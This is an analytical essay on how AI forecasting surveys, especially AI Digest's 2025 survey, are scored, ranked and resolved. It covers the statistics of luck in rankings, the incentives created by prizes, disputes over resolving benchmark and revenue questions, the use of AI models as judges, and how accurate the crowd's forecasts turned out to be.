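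For example, if three people give densities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 at the outcome, each log score is ln 2, or 0.69, higher than the next. The best forecaster beats the others by 0.69 and 1.39, and the average of these, 1.04, is the peer score. The middle forecaster gets 0 and the last gets −1.04. Metaculus multiplies these scores by 100. It also halves numerical scores, judging by the highest possible scores it lists, which are 691 for yes-or-no questions and 408 for numerical ones. The halving keeps numerical scores from dominating the total.

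A peer score adjusts for difficulty, since a question that everyone finds hard lowers everyone's log score. It also doesn't penalize mistakes that all entrants share. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that she "completely bombed" the revenue question with her forecast of about $17 billion, yet she finished third in the AI Digest survey. Her forecast was slightly closer to the outcome than the crowd median, so it may not have lowered her score relative to other entrants.

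Questions on which people disagree widely still produce larger differences in score and therefore count for more. Dividing each question's scores by their spread could correct this, but it can also reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Witkowski and colleagues explain this problem for a similar method, which divides each score by the sum of everyone's scores. Because that sum depends on the outcome, a point is worth more under some outcomes than under others, and forecasters gain by adjusting their answers accordingly. The spread also depends on the outcome. Using a divisor fixed in advance avoids the problem.

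Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores. A skipped question counts as 0, the score of an average forecaster, so people who expect to do better than average have a reason to answer everything. Ranking by average score would reward people who answer a few questions and get lucky. In a 2025 tournament for forecasting bots, Metaculus found that the bots in 22nd and 24th place had average scores good enough for the top five, but had answered too few questions to tell whether they were good. To compare AI models that have answered different questions, Metaculus instead estimates a skill score from head-to-head results on the questions each pair shares.

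Someone who forecasts in November knows more than someone who forecast in January, so Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time a question is open. The score is 0 before their first forecast, and each forecast counts until they replace it. If an event happens early, the remaining days count as 0. Without that rule, someone could gain by forecasting nearly 100% at the start, when the question can resolve only if the event happens, and lowering the number later.

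This method suits a platform where people keep revising their forecasts. In a survey that people fill in once, organisers can rank early and late entrants separately. AI Futures Project does so for AI Digest's 2025 survey, where 138 of the 413 ranked entrants forecast before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at AI Futures Project, came 41st overall but eighth among those who entered before the announcement.

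### The AI Digest leaderboard

Neither AI Futures Project's account of AI Digest's leaderboard nor Epoch AI's analysis of the survey gives the scoring formula that Eli Lifland chose. Epoch AI reports that the scores ran from around −6 to 2. It also reports that, on the benchmark questions, entrants who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, while those who expected them later averaged +0.059.

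From these figures, the scores seem to be relative to the other entrants, with 0 about average and higher scores better. The long negative tail would also fit a rule that penalises confident errors heavily, such as the logarithmic score. But standardised errors could produce a similar pattern, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which method Lifland used.

The missing formula matters because entrants gave different amounts of information. Of the 380 people who answered the RE-Bench question, 149 gave a usable 80% interval. On the revenue question, 111 of 317 did. The organisers had to either score everyone on the median alone, which ignores the intervals, or assume an interval for people who hadn't stated one. A narrow assumed interval would have given those people very poor scores on the revenue question, and a wide one could have put them ahead of people who had honestly stated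 a narrower range.

Lifland scored and resolved the survey, but he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, so he could not gain publicly from a high rank. This is reasonable when reputation is the main thing at stake, but some conflicts remain, because three of his colleagues are named on the leaderboard and the survey tests views he published in *AI 2027*. Publishing the formula before entries opened would have protected him better from suspicion, because nobody can choose a formula to favour particular entrants before seeing their forecasts.

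### How much of a ranking is luck

Ten of the survey's eleven questions produced an answer, which is far too few to rank several hundred people. For example, if ten events each have a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A worse forecaster who says 60% every time gets a better score if at least six of the events happen, which has a 38% chance if the events are independent. MacKay estimates that, for a similar error, the worse forecaster's chance of scoring better is still 16% after 100 questions and falls to 2% after 400.

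The outcomes of questions about AI are correlated, because one strong new model can raise scores on several benchmarks and also bring in revenue. Binksmith and colleagues found that entrants' answers to most of the survey's questions were positively correlated too, so people who expected a high score on one benchmark tended to expect high scores on others. An optimist therefore does well on many questions at once in a year of fast progress and badly on many in a slow year. If each pair of the ten events in the example has a correlation of 0.3, the worse forecaster's chance of winning rises to roughly 45%.

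The same approach gives an estimate for a whole leaderboard. Let the entrants' typical errors range evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and let half of them lean too high on every question and half too low. All true chances are again 50%. An entrant whose error is e loses e² per question on average, and this is the part of the score that reflects skill. Across the entrants, it has a variance of 0.00072. The part due to luck has an average variance of

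(0.03/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

for n questions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ.

| Questions | Variance from skill | Variance from luck | Share due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, independent | 0.00072 | 0.0003 | 29% |
| 10, independent | 0.00072 | 0.0030 | 81% |
| 10, correlation 0.3 | 0.00072 | 0.0111 | 94% |

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, ten questions contain about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. The model also overstates luck in other ways. Numerical answers provide more information than yes-or-no answers to evenly balanced questions, and the entrants near −6 probably scored low because they forecast poorly. The share due to luck in AI Digest's survey was therefore probably below 94%, but it is unlikely to have been small among the people in the middle of the table.

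First place is even less reliable than this suggests. Aldous (*A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, 2019) simulated tournaments with 100 independent questions and 300 contestants, whose errors also ranged from 0 to 30 points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. The less accurate ones give more varied probabilities, and among so many of them a few will, by luck, have erred toward the actual outcome on most questions.

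When Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters by giving every contestant an error of at least 15 points, better contestants were more likely to win, though the winner was still often not among the very best. That version is probably closer to AI forecasting, where nobody is near perfect. Aldous also warns that the simulations assume that contestants' errors are independent, whereas real contestants read the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

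Real tournaments have the same difficulty. MacKay won a contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 on the Brier score, but calculates that a convincing win needed a margin of about 0.02. The leading 15 to 20 entrants could be ranked with confidence only to within three to five places. In Metaculus's 2025 bot tournament, a team of ten bots scored 20 points below a team of professional forecasters over 93 questions, with a 95% range of about 9 points either way. With ten questions of the same kind, the range would have been about 30 points either way, too wide to show which team was better.

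Picking out the best forecaster takes more questions when there are more entrants, but the number rises slowly. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that the number of questions needed to pick a near-best forecaster reliably grows at least in proportion to log(n)/ε², where n is the number of entrants and ε is how far from the best the chosen forecaster may be. Halving the permitted gap therefore quadruples this minimum, while going from 20 entrants to 400 only doubles it. An organiser who wants a meaningful ranking should add questions on unrelated subjects. Giving related questions less weight, as Metaculus does, is also a partial remedy, because it stops one development from deciding the whole order.

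### Why prizes reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. An entrant who only wants to finish first has a different aim, because an average score close to the top doesn't help them.

Witkowski and colleagues give a counterexample in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins a prize. One believes the event is 80% likely and knows that the other will say 90%. If she honestly says 80%, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Saying 95% instead would let her win whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) adds the case of someone who believes 50% while rivals say 10% and 90%. An honest answer can never win, because one of the rivals is always closer to the outcome.

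Numerical forecasts have the same problem. In another example from Witkowski and colleagues, three people know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them says 0.49, that person wins whenever the quantity is below about 0.49, nearly half the time. In the 2025 survey, an entrant whose real median for revenue was $16 billion, and who expected the crowd to say the same, could have improved their chance of beating everyone by answering slightly higher or lower.

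No choice of scoring rule removes this incentive completely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, without any randomness, the contest can't always make the honest forecast strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so different forecasts must sometimes lead to the same results.

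Some contestants exploit this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball run by the data science company Kaggle, modelled both the games and what his competitors were likely to submit, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. In MacKay's football contests, where people submitted forecasts in rounds, some players near the end bet everything on one result. After the organisers switched to the logarithmic score, some of these players finished with minus infinity. Collecting all the forecasts in advance, as AI Digest did, prevents late gambling, but an entrant can still exaggerate from the start.

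*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) criticised Metaculus for offering money for the top few places, which also discouraged people from sharing information with rivals. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

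That condition matters because squaring still rewards risk. A guaranteed total of 100 points earns 10,000 shares of the prize money, while an even gamble between 0 and 200 earns 20,000 on average. The advantage of gambling shrinks over many independent questions, because the square of a skilled forecaster's expected total grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to the number. With ten related questions, gambling could still increase a forecaster's expected winnings.

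Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery instead. Each of the n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it according to the entrant's score R, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the others)

Entrants can't change each other's scores, so each maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which under a proper rule means reporting what she believes. With R as 1 minus the Brier penalty, the forecaster who believes 80% and faces a rival at 90% has, by her own estimate, a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%.

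The lottery encourages honest forecasts, but chance largely decides who wins. With n entrants, nobody's probability of winning can exceed 2/n, which is less than half a percent for 413 entrants. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost certainly picks the most accurate forecaster. With ten questions and 413 entrants, however, at least 403 people would win no lottery, and winning two by luck would probably be enough for first place.

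## Deciding what happened a year later

Every score and ranking depends on the official answer to each question, and many questions about AI take some judgement to answer. To resolve a question, the organiser gathers evidence, applies the resolution criteria, publishes the answer with reasons, hears objections and corrects mistakes.

### One question from evidence to correction

AI Digest's 2025 question about OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, was hard to settle from the benchmark's own leaderboard because the maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and new results were mostly for the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, Josh You of Epoch AI argued that these results should not count because they did not meet the same standard as earlier scores. Eli Lifland, who decided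 the survey's answers, agreed that the original tasks should settle the question if possible. He planned to email the maintainers and, if they had no score for the original version, either make a best guess or annul the question.

A best guess would have been hard to make because the revision raised some scores and lowered others, and no single adjustment could convert between them. According to a comparison posted by a trader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26% to 28% on the original tasks and about 36% on the revised ones, while OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Traders later bet on the understanding that the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, counted.

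Applying the criteria was also difficult. A system could not cost more than a human doing the same work, but for CoAct-1, a leading system, the developers reported a score of about 61% and no cost. The rules also barred systems from submitting several answers and keeping the one the grader marked correct. One trader examined a system that explored several courses of action but completed only one, and decided that it complied because nothing told the system which course was right. The trader compared it to a person thinking through the options before acting.

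The organisers first gave the answer as 66.3%, the same figure as in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. They later raised it to 72.6%, as Epoch AI notes in a correction to its own analysis. The lower figure may have come from the leaderboard's default view. Traders on Manifold had noticed that this view showed only one class of system, while the question covered all of them.

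The crowd's median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The correction also moved the best AI system from six points below computer science students, who had completed 72.4% of the original tasks, to just above them, although the AI and student scores come from different versions of the test. On Manifold, the correction moved the answer from the 60–70% range to the 70–80% range, and that decided which traders got paid.

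### Scores with tasks missing

The rules for RE-Bench, the benchmark of AI research tasks, called for the best average score on its seven original tasks. The official answer, 1.13, came from only five of them. A strict organiser could have rejected it, but would then have had to annul the question or use an old score that was clearly out of date. The organisers, Binksmith and colleagues, had also given some warning by tracking progress in their May 2025 update with another five-task result, which they had read off a graph by eye.

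The AI system averaged 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, but the two missing tasks could have changed its score considerably. If it had averaged 0.5 on those two, its score on all seven would have been (5 × 1.13 + 2 × 0.5)/7, or 0.95. If it had averaged 1.5, its score would have been 1.24. The median forecast of 1.1 would have been exactly right if the system had averaged 1.025 on the missing tasks. The crowd did well on the available evidence, but the near-perfect match is partly an accident of which five tasks the evaluation covered.

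The results for Cybench, the benchmark of hacking problems, also left out a task, but this made little difference. Planned Obsolescence explains that Anthropic had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, of which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32, or 82%. With the last task included, the score would have been 80% or 82.5%, so the median forecast of 62% was far too low either way.

### Company scores and independent scores

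An AI company and an outside tester can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. On FrontierMath, the organisers' starting score for o3, based on OpenAI's results, was about five points higher than the score Epoch AI measured. The final answer came from Epoch AI's tests, and the crowd's median forecast missed it by only 0.7 points. If the organisers had accepted company figures at the end of the year, that forecast could easily have looked several points too low.

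There are good reasons to prefer the independent figure. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark, and Binksmith and colleagues note that the company had access to all the problems and solutions except for 50 held-back questions. An outside tester also treats every company's models the same way. But an outsider may not have tested the best model by the deadline, and may not know how to get the best performance from it. A question writer can choose either source, but should use the same one for the starting figure and the answer.

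### When a company rewrites its own ratings

Four questions in the survey depended on how OpenAI rated the dangers of its models. Two resolved early, because Deep Research reached Medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini reached Medium on autonomy before OpenAI replaced its rating framework in April 2025. The new framework dropped persuasion, so the organisers annulled the question about it.

The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk was harder to resolve because OpenAI's new framework had a category only for biological and chemical risk. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question because of this change, but they later resolved it as yes.

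OpenAI's decisions in the meantime explain the change of mind. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can act on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, meaning that it could give meaningful help to a novice. But OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution, and Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quotes its statement that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. Epoch AI judges that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met it.

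Someone could still object to the verdict because the category in the question no longer existed, the new one was narrower, and treating a model as High is not quite the same as measuring it at High. But both frameworks set the High level at meaningful help for people without expert knowledge, and the question was about what OpenAI would report, so yes seems the better answer. Annulling the question would also have hidden one of the crowd's clearest mistakes, since the median forecast of 30% gets a Brier penalty of 0.49 if the answer is yes and none if the organisers annul the question.

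But the reversal was a problem for anyone who had read the May update, because they had reason to think the question no longer mattered. The organisers could have avoided this by stating in the original rules what they would do if OpenAI replaced its framework, or by waiting until the end of the year to announce their decision.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

The revenue forecasts for 2026 are still open in early December, but the figures published so far support more than one answer. News outlets widely reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The larger figure was an attempt to show investors what OpenAI's revenue would look like under the accounting method of its rival Anthropic, so the lower one did not mean that OpenAI's business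 had shrunk.

The two methods differ on sales through partners such as cloud providers. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an AI model, and the provider keeps $20 (an invented figure). Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and a $20 expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which here would be $80. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Mills cites the accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

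Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The table adds the two companies' revenues and shows how an organiser would resolve an invented question about whether the total is above $140 billion. It leaves out xAI, whose annualized revenue was below $1 billion before SpaceX acquired it, according to Epoch AI.

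| Accounting method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total | Above $140 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | No |
| Partner sales in full for both | $70 billion | $81 billion | $151 billion | Yes |
| Own share only for both | $50 billion | Under $81 billion | Under $131 billion | No |

The choice can also reverse a ranking. An entrant who forecast $120 billion beats one who forecast $160 billion if the answer is $131 billion, but loses if it is $151 billion. The choice makes little difference for Ajeya Cotra because her forecast was very wide. $131 billion is at about the 56th percentile of the curve fitted earlier to her three percentiles, and $151 billion is at about the 60th.

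The rules for the 2025 survey specified "publicly reported" revenue, and OpenAI's figures of $50 billion and $70 billion both qualify. The $50 billion figure seems the better choice because using each company's own method again keeps the beginning and end of the year comparable. The companies already counted revenue differently at the time of the starting figure, about $30 billion for December 2025, and forecasters multiplied that figure by the growth they expected. The best argument for $70 billion is that adding $50 billion to $81 billion mixes two different quantities, and an organiser who had to decide in late September would probably have used $70 billion.

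The revenue figure also depends on the period it covers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Multiplied by four, that is $68 billion, which is lower than the $81 billion run rate at the end of October largely because revenue was still rising. The December figure could be higher again, though *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply.

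### Authors who grade themselves

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. It sets out three rules to limit the problem. It never edits the wording of a prediction after publication, it gives a one-line reason for each verdict, and it doesn't quietly revise verdicts. It also tells readers to treat partial verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

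The authors can count a prediction as partial if the event happened on a different scale, if someone other than the named company or group led the trend, or if a figure came close to a threshold without crossing it. Their definition is loose, since many failed predictions got some trend right. They don't always apply it in their own favour. They describe their prediction about AI on Apple's devices as the right trend with the wrong protagonist. That fits their definition of a partial, but they list it as a miss.

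Outsiders found the authors strict in grading their 2024 predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz counted five correct out of ten and called the grading tough but fair. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought several of the failures were borderline and that the authors could have given themselves seven or eight. One borderline prediction was that early enforcement of the EU's AI Act would be softer than expected. Mowshowitz recorded the verdict as a no, but Air Street Capital's scorecard now lists it as a partial, because the European Commission phased in the obligations and relied on a voluntary code first.

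Mowshowitz may have reduced three grades to two. If the authors added the partial grade later, they should say so, given their own rule about revisions. The number of full hits is five either way, but half credit for the two partials now listed for that year raises the accuracy from 50% to 60%. A reputation for strict grading doesn't guarantee that later years will be graded strictly. In October 2026 the authors graded the prediction about a major lab's return to open models as a hit by counting companies that Mowshowitz had not considered major labs.

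### Organisers and markets

A survey organiser has less at stake than an author grading their own predictions, and can ask a benchmark's creators for missing information, as Lifland proposed for OSWorld. But an organiser's mistakes spread further, because other forecasting sites often adopt the result. Manifold's rules for the OSWorld question named AI Digest as the source, so the market's result was not an independent check on what had happened.

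Markets are more useful at the objection stage. Before the market resolved on 17 January 2026, traders compared the two versions of OSWorld, checked the rule on repeated attempts and looked beyond the leaderboard's default view. By the end, they gave the correct range a probability of 83% and the range containing the organisers' first answer 7%. Traders have a financial motive to find errors, but also to argue for whichever reading pays them. Manifold uses play money, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

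### AI models as judges

If the State of AI Report did not grade one of its predictions, Mowshowitz planned to give the exact wording to Anthropic's strongest model and accept its answer. He thought a majority vote among models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be better, but preferred to keep things simple. The report graded all ten predictions, so he did not need the model to grade any of them.

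Cotra used AI models more extensively when she checked ten of her 2026 forecasts in August. In January she had planned to rely on friends who understood AI well for anything hard to test, but in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she delegated much of the work to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. The two models gave different answers on whether AI could yet organise a birthday party for some 20 children and adults. Fable answered that AI had probably done it already without anyone documenting it publicly, while Sol answered that AI probably couldn't do it yet.

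The disagreement comes from the prediction's wording. It was about what AI could do, so an undocumented party would count, but it is hard to see how anyone could verify one. Cotra leaned toward Sol, but then considered that AI might manage the party if someone spent more on the attempt than a children's party is worth, and called the result unclear.

Agreement between the models did not settle a question either. Both answered that AI could probably make a decent simple game from a one-paragraph request, and cited games on sale whose makers advertised them as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that people had contributed much more than one paragraph to most of these games. Asking for specific examples was a better check than asking for a verdict. On a prediction about short films, Fable at first answered that AI had succeeded, but when Cotra asked both models for the best examples, they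 found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated judge is right. The researchers, who work at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, had AI write 1,499 questions about late 2025 on subjects such as policy, markets and court cases. Three copies of a system based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro then searched the web and resolved each question separately. On the 131 questions where the three disagreed, a system based on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the tie.

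An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found that the automated judge had made four errors. It had wrongly resolved one question as yes and one as no, and had resolved two that it should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% range of 1.6% to 9.8%. If errors were independent, a list of ten predictions that were equally easy to judge would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong verdict.

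The judge's main weakness was that it annulled too few questions. The expert found that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled because the necessary data was unavailable, and the system had annulled one of them. It annulled only five in the whole set, while the expert's sample suggests the number should have been closer to 60. Claude made all five annulments. The Gemini systems tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Such a judge would tend to give a definite answer to a question like the one about persuasion.

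The accuracy of about 95% was also measured on unusually clear questions. Before anyone made a forecast, Bosse and colleagues kept only the questions that another AI system rated as very certain to be resolvable automatically. A forecast from a yearly list that relies on a word such as "meaningful" would probably not have passed. Newer models may well make fewer factual errors than those from 2025, but better research can't supply a definition that the forecaster left out. AI models seem most useful for finding evidence and giving a first verdict that a person then checks, which is roughly how Cotra used them.

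### The letter and the spirit

Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to write from scratch a paper that could be published at a top venue in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. When she announced on X that her prediction had failed, several people objected that AI could not explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself. She concluded that the prediction's wording left the result ambiguous, but that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit", since she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

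One reason to grade a prediction by its exact wording is that the forecaster's probability applies to that wording. Writing a whole paper is harder than finding a proof, so a forecaster should give it a lower probability, and it is unfair to score that probability against the easier task. Another reason is that a grader who can appeal to the spirit of a prediction can excuse almost any failure. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It graded this a miss in 2019. Chips were at the centre of US export controls by 2022, but the authors kept the verdict on the grounds that a prediction with a one-year deadline has to come true within the year.

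The wording of a prediction can also change when people work from memory. In January, Cotra predicted that AI would not match a top player at the video game Slay the Spire 2. In her August review, she wrote of a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is probably an easier standard. AI had met neither standard, so the change did not affect the result, but it could have in a closer case.

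On the other hand, the exact words usually stand in for something the forecaster cares about, and no one can foresee every way in which the two will differ. If AI systems produced major proofs but wrote them up badly, it would be odd to conclude that little happened that year. A literal reading can also throw away good evidence. Under such a reading, the organisers of the AI Digest survey would have annulled the question about biological risk because OpenAI had renamed a category.

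A verdict based on the spirit of a prediction is more believable when it counts against the person giving it. Cotra's Brier penalty on her maths prediction, for example, is 0.64 if it is scored as beaten and 0.04 if AI fails to meet the wording by the end of the year. Scoring by the letter is still safer wherever the wording gives an answer, because entrants know the wording in advance. The spirit is a reasonable guide where the rules have a gap. A grader can also note that a prediction failed on a technicality without changing the score.

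## The record of the AI Digest surveys

The 421 people who entered AI Digest's survey about 2025 were mostly newcomers to AI who expected it to advance quickly. Only about one in seven reported more than five years of professional or academic experience in the field. Half expected human-level machines by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Binksmith and colleagues note that three well-known AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, shared their own forecasts, which probably brought in some of their followers. Those followers may have seen the forecasts before making their own.

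### Forecasts and outcomes

| Question | Starting figure | Crowd median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
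| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on cybersecurity | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model Medium or higher on autonomy | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model High or higher on persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | Annulled |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
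| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on everything else. It wrote this before the organisers raised the OSWorld answer from 66.3% to 72.6%. With the corrected answer, the crowd underestimated progress on two of the five benchmarks by more than 12 points.

The benchmark forecasts were still much more accurate than assuming no change. Copying the first starting score for each of the four percentage benchmarks would have produced errors of 26 to 48 points, while the crowd's errors ranged from less than 1 point to 20.

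### Why the benchmark forecasts missed

Only a few dozen entrants explained their answers, so their reasons only hint at what the whole group was thinking. The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Many of those entrants wrote that its tasks looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies not to disclose high scores. The starting figure was also ten points too low. Evidence of faster progress appeared within months of the survey closing. By May 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research had scored 70% on the company's own set of professional hacking problems, on which o1 had scored 23%.

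SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some entrants argued that programming suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies trained their models to do well on this test. Others expected scores to climb quickly to the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%.

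A simpler explanation may be that many entrants started from too high a score. The median forecast of 88% was about 16 points above o3's 71.7%, which did not count under the survey's rules. The best qualifying score in December 2024 was 62%, and adding 16 points to that gives 78%, slightly below the outcome. This could explain much of the overshoot but not all of it, because some entrants started from 55%.

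Entrants disagreed about what made the OSWorld tasks difficult. Those with high forecasts thought it was an engineering problem that more effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks depended on understanding images of the screen, which language models did badly. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated because AI can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, though probably few people knew this at the time.

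The median RE-Bench forecast was close to the result, but the reasons forecasters gave were not especially strong. People who forecast 1.2 or more pointed out that the tasks give fast feedback and companies would optimise for them. People who forecast less than 0.9 offered little explanation, and one called their own forecast a naive guess. Those in between tended to extrapolate past progress, but got different forecasts from different data. The median was therefore accurate partly because individual errors cancelled out, and partly because of the five-task evaluation used to determine the result.

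### OpenAI's risk ratings

The crowd gave better than even odds that the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings would rise from Low to Medium, and both did. Both areas depend heavily on programming and computer use, where entrants expected rapid progress. The crowd gave only a 30% chance to the rise in the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, mainly because entrants underestimated how much AI could help people without expert knowledge. Epoch AI notes that a separate study found that superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake.

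The Brier penalties on the three resolved questions are 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for the third rating. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the organisers had annulled the third question, as they planned to in May 2025, the average would have been 0.14. Three questions are too few to judge the crowd's skill at forecasting risk, especially when one disputed verdict changes the average this much.

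### Why revenue was nearly twice the forecast

Epoch AI considers three explanations for the revenue miss: entrants misread the question, they started from an outdated figure, or growth really was surprising.

Misreading the question probably explains little, because anyone who multiplied the survey's annualized figures by a growth rate, as Cotra did, got an annualized answer however they read the question.

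The effect of the outdated figure is harder to assess. The crowd forecast $16 billion, 3.4 times the $4.7 billion that entrants saw, while actual revenue grew to about 4.8 times the true end-of-2024 figure of $6.4 billion. If entrants treated $4.7 billion as a December figure, the low starting point accounts for about half of the miss on a log scale, and underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

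But OpenAI's part of the $4.7 billion dated from August, and the survey's background material gave the month. An entrant who noticed this had to allow for 16 months of growth, and growing 3.4-fold in 16 months means growing about 2.5-fold in a year. Applying that rate to the correct $6.4 billion gives $16 billion again. The old figure may therefore have made no difference to careful readers' forecasts. Many entrants wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year, which also fits this reading.

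The background material also contained good reasons for a higher forecast. It gave OpenAI's annualized revenue as $1.3 billion in October 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $0.1 billion in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. It also included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. The table shows the forecasts that different ways of using these figures would have produced.

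| Method | Annualized revenue, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Crowd median | $16 billion |
| True end-of-2024 total, tripled | $19 billion |
| OpenAI's projection met through steady growth (OpenAI alone) | About $21 billion |
| Past growth of OpenAI and Anthropic continued separately | About $25 billion |
| Outcome | $30.4 billion |

Extrapolating the companies separately matters because Anthropic was small but growing much faster than OpenAI. Entrants who added the revenues and then applied a single growth rate missed this. On the logarithmic measure, the difference between $25 billion and $30.4 billion is about a third of the crowd's total error, and is the part most likely to have been a real surprise. This estimate benefits from hindsight, though, because OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August 2024, which could reasonably have suggested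 a slowdown.

A second group of forecasters made nearly the same error, though they probably saw the same background figures as the January entrants. In February 2025, seven people on Metaculus had a combined median of $15.7 billion. They gave a 25% chance of more than $29.8 billion, so the outcome was well above what they expected but not shocking. By August, when most of the information that the January entrants lacked had arrived, the Metaculus estimate had risen to $29.9 billion, with 13 forecasters.

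### Public concern

The crowd's largest error, measured as a ratio, was on public concern about technology. Its forecast of 2% was 3.2 times the outcome, while actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. In April 2025, about 2% of Gallup's respondents named crime, education or race relations as the top problem, so the median entrant in effect expected technology to be named as often as those subjects within a year.

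Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected AI to disrupt the job market or fears about its safety to spread. Epoch AI suspects that many others just chose a small round number. Because the starting figure was below 0.5%, the difference between 1% and 2% greatly changes the ratio, but it may have felt unimportant to respondents. They were also unusually worried about AI, and people who think about a subject every day can easily overestimate how much others think about it.

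### Before and after o3

Of the ranked entrants, 138 answered before OpenAI announced o3 and 275 answered afterwards. The two groups form a natural experiment on how forecasters respond to surprising news, although they were not randomly assigned and few people, if any, answered twice.

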